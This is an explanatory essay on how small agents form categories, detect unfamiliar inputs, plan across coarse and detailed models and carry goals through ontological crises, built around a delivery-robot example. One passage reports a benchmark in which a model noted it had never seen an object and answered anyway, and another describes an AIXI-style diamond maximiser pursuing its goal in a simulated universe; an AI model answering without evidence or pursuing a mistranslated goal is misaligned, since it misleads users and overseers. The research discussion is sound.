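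The example takes the grouping of the first ten doors as given. The full model considers every possible grouping, of which there are 115,975 for ten doors and about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ for a hundred. Anderson's shortcut puts each object into its most probable group when it arrives and never moves it, so the result depends heavily on the order of the objects. Sanborn and colleagues tried other shortcuts from statistics, including one that keeps a single grouping and assigns each new object to a group at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This method fitted people's judgements well. It also suits a small agent, which has to remember only one grouping, though an unlucky early choice can still mislead the agent.

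Two older accounts correspond to opposite extremes of this approach. A prototype model has one group per category and compares new objects with a single stored typical member. An exemplar model stores every known member, so each object is its own group. Prototypes take little memory but misrepresent varied categories. If half of the blocked doors are shut and the rest are jammed half-open, the average blocked door is a quarter open, which matches none of them. Exemplars avoid this problem but require far more memory. Anderson's model can use an intermediate number of groups, such as one for shut doors and another for jammed ones.

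### Should the robot try a half-open door?

None of these models says what the agent should do once it has matched a door to a category. Suppose the robot gains 10 points by getting through a passable door, loses 30 by trying a blocked one, and gets 0 for turning back. If a door is passable with probability $p$, trying it is worth

$$10p - 30(1-p)$$

on average. This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75.

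The robot's sensor reports each door as open, half-open or shut. As before, 90% of doors are passable, but the readings don't always show which ones, because a half-open door may be jammed and a shut one may open with a push.

| Reading | Probability if passable | Probability if blocked | Share of all doors | Chance that the door is passable | Average result of trying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
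| Open | 0.88 | 0.10 | 80.2% | 0.99 | +9.5 |
| Half-open | 0.10 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 0.60 | −6 |
| Shut | 0.02 | 0.30 | 4.8% | 0.375 | −15 |

By Bayes' rule, a half-open door has a 0.09/0.15 = 0.6 chance of being passable, since the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for passable and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for blocked. The robot should turn back even though the door is probably passable, so it would make the wrong choice if it kept only the more probable category.

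Suppose the designer saves memory by merging "open" and "half-open" into "not shut". A passable door is "not shut" with probability 0.98, and a blocked one with probability 0.7. The chance that a "not shut" door is passable is therefore 0.882/0.952, or about 0.93, so the robot always tries it. It now loses an average of 6 points at each half-open door. These are 15% of all doors, so the merger lowers the robot's average score by 0.9 points per door approached.

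Without a sensor, a robot that tried every door would average 6 points per door. With the sensor, it averages 7.62 using three categories and 6.72 using the merged category. The merger therefore loses more than half of the points the sensor adds. But merging "half-open" with "shut" would lose no points, because the robot should turn back from both. Either merger leaves two categories, which fit in one bit.

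The robot would have trouble discovering the bad merger from experience. It expects to get through 93% of doors that are not shut, and it does, so its probabilities are calibrated for the categories it has. To find the mistake, it would have to notice that most of its failures happen at half-open doors, but it no longer records which doors are half-open.

### Other ways to get a category wrong

Borderline cases cause mistakes even with good categories. The sensor turns a continuous angle into one of three readings, so a small error near a border can change the reading. The error does little harm where the two possible actions are almost equally good. Trying a door with a 0.74 chance of being passable loses only 0.4 points on average. But if the border between "half-open" and "open" falls among doors with a 0.95 chance of being passable, a small error can make the robot turn back and give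 up 8 points. The designer should therefore put the border where the best action changes, whether or not the doors on either side look different.

A feature can also stop indicating the category when conditions change. On a hot day, the caretaker props passable doors half-open to let air through. The robot now reads a passable door as "half-open" with probability 0.6 and "open" with probability 0.38. The chance that a half-open door is passable rises to 0.9, but the robot still turns back. It loses 6 points at each half-open door, and these are now 60% of all doors, so it loses 3.6 points per door approached. A robot with the merged category "not shut" still averages 6.72 points, while the robot with three categories averages 3.12. This loss is four times the 0.9 points that distinguishing half-open from open doors gained on an ordinary day.

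*OGAM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Four control programs succeeded on all ten standard instructions. When the experimenters changed the wording but kept the task and scene the same, success fell to 48% for the weakest program and 92% for the strongest. The wording no longer indicated the task as reliably. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that a warning system's threshold, set under familiar conditions, can also become unreliable when a robot's surroundings or instructions change.

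Some cases fit none of the agent's categories. An agent can't discover this from Bayes' rule, just as the coin-watcher didn't discover from it that both hypotheses were false. Suppose a passable door produces some strange reading once in a million times, and a blocked door once in a hundred million. The odds are then 900 to 1 that the door is passable, so the robot is almost certain, although neither kind of door would normally produce the reading. Anderson's model does better because it always keeps some probability for a new group, but it can detect novelty only in features it already measures. If the building gets a glass door and the infrared light passes straight through, the sensor gives an ordinary "open" reading.

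### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Researchers call the problem of noticing such cases out-of-distribution detection. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a basic form in which a detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and rejects any input whose score reaches a threshold.

Many detectors take their score from an ordinary classifier, for instance by treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue against this because a classifier has learned only what separates its own categories from each other. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the plane has the features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods also accepted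 more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These methods also tended to confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that show several objects, since a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give those.

Suppose some of the robot's doors are glass, always blocked and always read as "open", and such a detector catches 40% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary doors. On average, the detector then saves the robot 12 points per glass door and loses it 0.38 points per ordinary door, which is 5% of the 7.62 points that door would have earned. It is therefore worth using only if more than about 3% of doors are glass.

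An alternative is to measure how far a network's internal features for an input are from those for familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this method to try to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The usual measure of a detector is the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would achieve 50%. This detector achieved 53.7%, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

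The most natural remedy is to add a category for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues gave a network two familiar categories, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Other methods also have trouble with unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for an older detector whose familiar inputs were small photographs of ten kinds of object. The detector wrongly accepted 48% of similar photographs of other things, but 23% of handwritten digits.

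Published results can make novelty detectors look better than they are. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that researchers often fit a detector to some images from an unfamiliar collection and test it on others from the same collection, so it may have learned to recognise that collection instead of unfamiliarity in general. When Lee and Kang tested one fitted detector on other collections, its score fell from 94.5% to 74.7% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A formula that uses no unfamiliar examples scored 80.8%, so the fitting made detection worse. For networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the fitted detector fell from 98.9% to 91.7% but still beat the formula's 89.1%. An agent's designer should therefore judge a detector by its performance on kinds of novelty that weren't used to build it.

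A monitor can also look for signs of failure instead of unfamiliarity. The monitor in *OGAM* checks whether the robot's control program is attending to the right object. It caught between 87% and 100% of failures, depending on the program, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful attempts. A detector with the worst of these rates would be worth using on the delivery robot if at least 1.4% of doors were glass. In most of the failures that the monitor didn't catch, the program attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

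An agent can notice a gap in its knowledge and still not act on it. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, after they had explored a scene. A model was supposed to decline any question whose evidence it had never found. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1% of unanswerable questions, while three other models declined 32% to 42% of those whose evidence they had never found. Claude Opus almost never declined. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. Answering was sensible under the scoring, because declining an answerable question earned nothing. Similarly, a robot that lost nothing by trying blocked doors would try every door, however well it could detect the blocked ones.

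The best method may also depend on why an input fits no category. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) strengthened internal features that they had found to be active when a model declined to answer. On a fairly small vision-language model, this worked best when the question didn't suit the image. When the right answer was missing from a list of options, rejecting answers when the model was uncertain remained competitive. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal determines when a model should decline.

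### What connects a category to the world?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a system can mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Harnad compared ungrounded symbols to a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up one word after another and never reach a meaning. Harnad proposed that some symbols must name categories that the system can recognise through its senses. The system can then build other symbols from these, as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse.

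The calculations about half-open doors assume that most doors the robot reads as "open" are open, but nothing in the arithmetic ensures this. Suppose a technician swaps two wires, so that shut doors read "open" and open doors read "shut". The robot's calculations don't change, so it still expects to gain 9.5 points at each door that reads "open", but it now loses an average of 15.

Pfeifer and Scheier make a related criticism of a standard psychological model, in which one unit of a neural network becomes active for each category. Only the modeller's label connects that unit to chairs or tables. Observers can also attribute categories to an agent that has none. Some simple robots had one rule, to turn away from anything that a side sensor detected. When left among foam cubes, the robots gathered the cubes into clusters in about 20 minutes. They had no sensor at the front, so they pushed any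 cube they met head-on until a side sensor detected another cube, then turned away. The robots had no category for cubes, and would mostly have avoided them if their sensors had been moved to the front.

*Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent* (Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus, 2023) grounds categories in an agent's goals as well as its senses, and claims that no category exists without reference to a goal. For example, someone who needs to change a light bulb can see a chair as a stepstool. The robot example supports a weaker claim, that goals affect how likely a door must be to be passable before the robot should try it. If trying a blocked door lost the robot 10 points instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the robot should try half-open doors. But the chance that such a door is passable would still be 0.6, since this depends only on the doors and the sensor.

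Pfeifer and Scheier say that a robot has learned a category when it starts to treat members of that category differently from other objects. Their circling robot passes this test because it stopped trying to pick up large cylinders. But the test doesn't show which category it learned, since all the large cylinders were heavy and the robot turned slowly around all of them. It would probably also leave alone a large cylinder light enough to lift. The robot's category is closer to "things it turns slowly around" than to its designers' "too heavy", and the two match only as long as the large cylinders are the heavy ones.

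## What happens to plans and goals when models at different levels disagree?

The delivery robot has marked its first route as passable, but its sensor now detects a shut door there. Either the mark is out of date or the door will open with a push. The mark is part of a coarse model that stores one bit for the whole route, while the sensor reading is part of a more detailed model that represents each door. An agent that uses both has to decide when to check the detailed model and which one to rely on when they disagree.

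### Tables, chairs and atoms

A multi-level world-model combines several models of the same world at different levels of detail. Demski and Garrabrant call models of things like tables and chairs high-level. The article *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when considering aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when considering chemistry.

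Demski and Garrabrant compare this to having several probabilistic models of the world and only enough processing power to use the less accurate ones most of the time. They name three problems:

- when to move to a more detailed model;
- how to translate between models whose parts don't line up;
- what to do when the models contradict each other, which may only mean that the coarse one is approximate, or may mean that one of them needs revising.

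They don't solve these problems, and they think standard probability theory has little to offer. Their account also deals directly with only one of the three operations a small agent needs, coarse description. It involves attention only because the agent must decide when to look at more detail, and category matching only because translating from atoms to chairs requires deciding which atoms make up a chair. They don't explain how an agent makes either decision.

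### Planning with two levels

An agent can save a lot of effort by looking at details only where they could change its choice. *Abstracting Probabilistic Actions* (Haddawy and Doan, 2013) provides the basis for this. In its example, a truck can deliver tomatoes by a mountain road or a valley road. A planner can begin by treating both roads as one coarse action, "drive", with a range of probabilities for each result. Each coarse plan then has a range of expected utilities, and the planner can discard a coarse plan and all its detailed versions once another coarse plan is certain to be better.

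With a check during execution, this becomes a workable procedure for two levels:

1. *Plan coarsely.* Give each plan a range that covers every way its details might turn out.
2. *Discard.* Drop any plan whose best result is worse than another plan's worst.
3. *Check.* If several plans remain, look at the details that could decide between them.
4. *Act and compare.* Carry out the best plan, and stop to revise the model if something happens that it ruled out.

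Suppose a robot has three routes through a building, which take 10 to 18 minutes, 12 to 15 minutes and 19 to 25 minutes. It can rule out the third at once. The first route's time varies because a lift adds either nothing or seven minutes, and a stiff door adds up to one minute. The robot can choose between the first two routes by checking the lift, but not by checking the door. If the lift adds no time, the first route takes at most 11 minutes and the robot should take it. Otherwise the first route takes at least 17 minutes, and the second is better.

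The ranges also show when two models contradict each other. If the detailed model predicts 13 minutes for the first route, it agrees with the coarse model, but if it predicts 25, one of the two is wrong. Keeping the ranges narrow takes memory. Haddawy and Doan's planner can store a list of all the detailed probabilities behind a coarse action, or only the lowest and highest. With five levels and four versions of each action per level, the list would have 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. Storing only the two extremes takes far less memory but gives wider ranges, so the planner can discard fewer plans.

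Several systems use parts of this procedure. *REBA* (2015) describes a robot that plans with a coarse model and then, for each step, uses only the relevant part of a detailed one. The game-playing agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) has a program that compares the predicted screen with the real one after each move and stops at the first difference. In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026), a program checks whether each coarse action has a detailed counterpart and whether the detailed actions reach the goal. When a check fails, a language model uses the error to repair the coarse model.

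Sometimes no coarse plan works only because the model is too coarse. Suppose the robot's map merges two junctions, one with an exit to the north and the other with an exit to the east. A cautious planner can't rely on either exit, so it treats the merged junction as a dead end. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) automates the search for such mistakes. It treats planning as a game against an opponent and makes the coarse model pessimistic. When the model merges several states, the agent may use only moves available in all of them, but the opponent may use a move available in any of them. A plan that works in the coarse model therefore also works in the detailed one.

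If the agent can't reach its target in the coarse game, the program checks whether the opponent's winning strategy would be possible in the detailed game. If so, the target really is out of reach. If not, the failure was a false alarm, and the program splits the merged states that caused it and tries again. In one example, the agent can secure an average reward of 0.7 in the detailed game but only 0.15 in a coarse version. The finished model is detailed only where the plan requires it. This saves planning effort, but the program still has to consult the detailed game to find the false alarms.

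*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines sound abstractions, coarse models for which every plan has a detailed version that achieves the same goal. Such a model is very useful because the agent can work out the steps one at a time and never has to revise an earlier one. If a plan has five steps and there are ten ways to carry out each, the agent considers at most 50 options instead of 100,000 combinations.

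### Does the coarse model get actions right?

A coarse model can describe the world correctly and still be wrong about what an action would do. Causal abstraction is a formal test for this. An intervention sets part of the world to a chosen value from outside, as when a caretaker locks a door. There are two ways to predict its coarse result. One is to work out what happens in the detailed model and then describe the outcome coarsely. The other is to translate the situation and the intervention into coarse terms at the start and use only the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, require both ways to give the same result:

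$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big).$$

Here $M_L$ is the detailed model, $M_H$ the coarse one, $u$ the background conditions and $i$ the intervention. The functions $\tau$, $\tau_U$ and $\omega$ translate the detailed model's outcomes, conditions and interventions into those of the coarse model. The equation must hold for all conditions and for every intervention on an agreed list.

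The robot uses a single bit to represent its first route, which has five doors. Locking door 3 blocks the route regardless of the other doors, so its coarse counterpart is "block the route". Unlocking door 3 leaves the route passable or blocked, depending on the other four doors, so its coarse counterpart under Beckers and Halpern's rule is to do nothing.

| Blocked doors at the start | Action | Route, from the detailed model | Route, from the coarse model |
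|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lock door 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Door 4 | Lock door 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Door 3 | Unlock door 3 | Passable | Blocked |
| Doors 3 and 4 | Unlock door 3 | Blocked | Blocked |

Locking passes the test, but unlocking fails it whichever counterpart we choose, because the last two rows start with the same coarse description, "blocked", and end with different ones.

Beckers and Halpern give a similar example from physics. A detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and a coarse one contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone has no proper coarse counterpart, because doubling the mass doubles both energies but still leaves any combination of energies possible. They get a valid abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities together. So whether a coarse model is good enough depends on which actions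 the agent is considering. The robot should switch to the detailed model before it asks for a repair.

Few coarse models pass perfectly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the idea to models that nearly pass, and *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures the error as a distance between the two models' predictions. If the robot unlocks door 3 on a random day, the route is passable with probability 0.66, while the coarse model predicts 0.59. The distance is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite this small distance, on days when the route is blocked, the coarse model rules out a repair that would work 16% of the time.

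The test assumes a translation between levels, which can be hard to find. Natural latents would provide one where they exist. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of translation, a linear function from one model's features to another's. Such a function can turn the states of five doors into the number of passable doors, but not into "the route is passable", because no door contributes anything to that until all the others are passable too.

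### Why goals are about coarse things

Goals usually concern coarse objects. The robot's goal is to reach its destination, and it doesn't matter where each molecule of the robot ends up. Programmers also have to write goals in terms that people understand.

A coarse goal can also make planning easier. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained stacks of world-models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the next level down. One task was to get a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The higher levels kept information about the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs. The robot succeeded 73% of the time with three levels and 18% with a single level that used more computation.

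Dividing the journey into stages accounted for only part of the benefit. A system that also planned in stages, but used the same detailed description at every level, succeeded only about half as often as the three-level system. When the goal is a place, a description full of leg positions makes it hard to tell how close the robot is to it. The benefit isn't universal. Higher levels dropped little detail in environments where the fastest features changed less than twice as fast as the slowest. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%.

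### When the goal's objects disappear

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an agent should do in an ontological crisis, when its goal refers to things that a better model doesn't contain. An agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to score a state of the world. AIXI avoids the problem because its reward signal stays the same whatever model it uses. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward is only a proxy for it.

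An agent that never translates its goal could behave very strangely. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI whose goal is to have as much diamond as possible and which can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments would be a giant computer, made of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. The same article predicts that real agents will have trouble long before they discover new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it.

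### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc's method matches the states of the new model to those of the old one. Suppose the robot believes that a corridor has two cells, left and right, and its goal is to be in the right one. It can move left or right, and stays put if it is already at that end. Its sensor reads "dark" in the left cell and "light" in the right one. The robot then learns that there is a third cell in the middle, where the sensor reads "dark" half the time. It translates its goal in four steps:

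1. *Write down both models.* For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1.
2. *Match the states.* A table $\phi$ gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. Another table, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones. Despite its name, it needn't be an exact inverse.
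3. *Find the best match.* Choose both tables so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible.
4. *Translate the goal.* Score each new state by the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

In the third step, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big).$$

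$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. It is 0 if they agree, and infinite if the prediction gives probability 0 to something that can happen. The first term compares two predictions of what an action does in the new model. One comes directly from the new model. The other comes from translating the present state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. The second term does the same for sensor readings, and the last two swap the models. (The printed formula has extra translations in the sensor terms, apparently by mistake, since they don't fit the text or the sizes of the tables.)

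In the corridor, the left cell matches the old left cell and the right cell matches the old right one. The corridor is symmetrical, and the best match for the middle cell gives each side a probability of 1/2. If the middle cell matched the right one alone, the old model would predict "light" every time and the penalty for a dark reading would be infinite. It can't match the left one alone for the same reason. The new utilities are therefore 0 for the left cell, 1/2 for the middle and 1 for the right.

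It isn't clear that the middle cell should be worth 1/2. Suppose the robot can either stay there or take a gamble that puts it in the right cell with probability 0.4 and in the left cell otherwise. Under the translated goal, staying is better, because it scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.4. But if the recipient is waiting in the right cell, a robot that stays in the middle delivers nothing. The method assigns 1/2 only because the middle cell matches both old cells equally well, and it then treats this as half a delivery.

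de Blanc's own example has a corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four, and a goal of standing at the right-hand end. The translated goal is still to stand at that end, which seems right. But the middle cell of the five matches two old cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in either of those cells, the robot would have had the same difficulty. The search also found several different solutions, depending on where it started, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

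Even a perfect match can be ambiguous. Suppose the old and new models each contain two identical-looking rooms and a single action that moves the robot between them. Matching each room to itself gives a score of 0, the best possible, but so does matching each room to the other one. If the goal is to be in a particular room, the second match reverses it. The method can't distinguish the matches because de Blanc requires it to use only the structure of the states, not their names. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

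### Do goals survive new physics?

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. If so, people can keep their values when their low-level picture of the world changes completely. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives a rule for doing this. If something valuable turns out to be made of certain parts, then by default those parts in that arrangement are just as valuable. Someone who loves warmth has no reason to despair on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, because warm water is still warm. Saying there is "really no such thing as heat" is a value judgement that only basic things matter, which physics doesn't support.

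This seems right as advice to people, but it doesn't guarantee anything about artificial agents. Arbital accepts that an agent that stopped valuing warmth would be as consistent as one that still valued it. The argument appeals to the intuitions of someone who hasn't yet decided, and an agent may have no such intuitions. Its designer would have to build in both the rule and a reliable way to find the old objects in the new model.

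The argument is also of little help when the high-level object changes. Demski and Garrabrant mention this case only in a footnote, as one they would like to be able to address. An object may split in two, as when someone who values "heat" discovers that chili peppers and fireplaces are hot in different senses. A diamond-maker that learned about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. If the delivery robot's destination is "the accounts office", and the accounts department moves into two rooms on different floors, no fact about atoms determines where the robot should go.

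The object of a goal may also never have existed. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Arbital argues that someone who had come to value caloric should go back to the liking for warmth that led them to value it, rather than look for the nearest existing fluid. This requires the agent to have kept whatever its stated goal was based on. The agent could also ask its programmers, but *ontology identification* points out that its concept of a programmer might have broken down in the same crisis.

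### Goals as predictions about oneself

So far the agent's goal has been a separate item that its designer wrote down. A recent proposal for embedded agents instead defines goals using the agent's model of itself. Under this definition, the agent's goals are the events that are likely according to the model, but only if the agent acts to make them happen.

With its two-bit model, the delivery robot expects to deliver on 83% of days if it acts and never if it stays where it is, so the definition correctly counts delivering as a goal. But driving also drains the battery, which would stay nearly full if the robot didn't move. Draining the battery is even more likely than delivering and depends just as much on the robot's actions, so the definition wrongly counts it as a goal too. The definition can also miss real goals. If each route were passable on only 20% of days, the robot would deliver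 on at most 36% of days. Delivering would then be too unlikely to count as a goal, even though the robot would be trying just as hard to do it.

A better test would consider making deliveries and draining the battery separately. The robot would still make deliveries if it could charge as it drove, but it wouldn't run on a treadmill just to drain its battery. This test correctly identifies delivery as the goal, but it depends on what the robot would do in situations that its self-model may not cover.

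The essay *On Goal-Models* also treats a goal as a kind of model, one of how the agent wants the world to be, like an architect's vision of a cathedral, though it says the idea is still vague. One comment on the essay warns against assuming that the goal will be achieved and then doing whatever that assumption makes most likely. Suppose the robot took the first route on 90% of days and succeeded on 60% of them, and took the second on the other 10% of days and succeeded on 80% of them. The first route then accounts for 87% of all successful deliveries. A robot that assumed success and copied what it usually did on successful days would mostly take the first route, even though the second succeeds more often.

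Another comment on *On Goal-Models* suggests that goal-models could help in an ontological crisis, because they could represent how the parts of a goal fit together and why they matter. A robot that knew its parcels contained unpaid invoices could work out which of the two new accounts offices should get them. The delivery robot's four bits can't hold such reasons, so someone else would have to tell it where to go.

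## Can an agent make do with less model by sensing more or learning continually?

An agent that can't store a fact may be able to look it up when needed, or relearn it each time it matters. Either would let the agent plan with a smaller model. Roboticists tried the first method in the 1980s, and the second now has a mathematical theory.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs no internal copy as long as it senses the right things often enough. Brooks's group at MIT built robots on this principle. Each robot ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and each behaviour connected sensors to motors. If two behaviours gave conflicting commands, fixed wiring determined which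 took effect.

One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another. One behaviour found cans with a laser and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm started to move when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving things, and their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

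The delivery robot scores 0 if it meets a blocked door on its chosen route, so sensing each door on arrival comes too late to help. If the robot could turn back, it could try the first route and, if it met a blocked door, return and try the second. It would then deliver on 83% of days, as often as if it knew in advance which doors were blocked, without recording the condition of any door. It would still need one bit to record that it had already tried the first route. Otherwise it would take that route again, because the starting point looks the same both times.

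The robot also loses time by sensing late. If the doors are a minute apart, with the first a minute from the start, it wastes an average of 5.6 minutes on days when the first route is blocked. If a door locked behind the robot, it couldn't turn back.

### Which tasks need more than sensing?

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that sensing can control a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour. In a jigsaw, for example, the player can see from the pieces already on the table whether another piece fits, and a correct piece never gets in the way of later ones, so the player doesn't have to think ahead. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined. Control by sensing works only where the agent can perceive enough to choose its next move and a reasonable move doesn't lead into a trap.

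Kirsh takes Brooks to claim that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. To have a concept, in Kirsh's sense, is to be able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider that other things might have it too. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that an agent can't control by perception alone:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour it often has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of its senses, such as a future danger;
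- taking an objective view of a situation, as when it follows a new recipe or takes advice;
- solving problems, such as how much paper it needs to wrap a package;
- creative activity, such as conversation or music, which the surroundings don't dictate.

Many ordinary tasks combine steps that an agent can choose from what it currently senses with steps that depend on more than that. Someone making tea can pour and stir by watching the cup. But first they have to work out how much water and how many cups and biscuits their guests will need, and how to arrange the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. They can't work these things out from what they see in the kitchen.

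Kirsh points out that even a robot retracing its steps has to recognise from behind things it first saw from the front, so it must store something more general than a snapshot. Learning raises a similar problem. A robot that recognises drinks cans by a streak of red can't apply what it has learned to a coffee cup, because it has no description of what the two have in common.

Kirsh's examples are convincing, but some of his arguments rest only on its being hard to see how a robot could manage without concepts. The two sides also disagreed less than one would think from their slogans. Brooks describes another robot, Toto, that built a map. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, it assigned a small program to that place and linked it to the programs for neighbouring places. To reach a destination, it passed signals along these links. Toto had no central data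 structure, but the network of programs was plainly a model of the building.

### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Brooks doubted in 1990 that any theoretical result would soon show which way of organising intelligence was better. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result that bears on the question, that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals contains a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. They point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is supposed to show something similar, shows only that under strong assumptions a good controller acts deterministically, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every situation.

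The new theorem makes these assumptions:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and action, never change;
- the agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the lobby at some point, and press the button in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has at least 90% of the best possible chance of achieving each of these goals.

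Richens and colleagues define a world-model as an estimate of every transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They recover these estimates from the agent's choices alone. Planning derives actions from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and actions, and their method derives a model from actions and goals.

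### Reading a probability from a robot's choices

Suppose a sticking door opens on 60% of the robot's pushes, independently each time, and shuts again afterwards. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times;
- turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $r$ times.

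The robot's first turn commits it to one alternative. If $r$ is 5, "more than five" has a 63% chance, so the best robot turns right. If $r$ is 6, "at most six" has a 62% chance, so it turns left. The researcher sees the switch at 6 and can conclude that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 pushes, a switch at 60 would narrow that range to between 0.595 and 0.605.

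A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. The bound that Richens and colleagues print is

$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ is the researcher's estimate.

This bound has a short proof. The alternative the robot chooses must be at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as the other, so its probability is at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which is 0.47 for a failure rate of 0.1. At the number of openings where the robot switches, the chance of that many or fewer is therefore at least 47%, and so is the chance of that many or more. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, then implies that the switch is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average number of openings. The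 standard deviation for $m$ pushes is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. Dividing the number of openings by $m$ gives an estimate of the probability. Each push uses two subgoals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result, and the first turn uses another, so $n = 2m + 1$.

A hundred pushes therefore require a goal of depth 201. For the sticking door and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most

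$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{200 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.052.$$

Even a robot with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would reveal the probability to within 0.155, and to within 0.016 at depth 20,001. An agent with any guaranteed competence at very long goals must therefore contain an accurate model.

The requirement is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened on only one push in 1,000, the error bound at depth 201 would be 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. A fairly competent robot might have no information about whether the door could open at all. This matters if the rare event is a disaster, because an agent can do well on nearly all its goals without learning that the disaster is possible.

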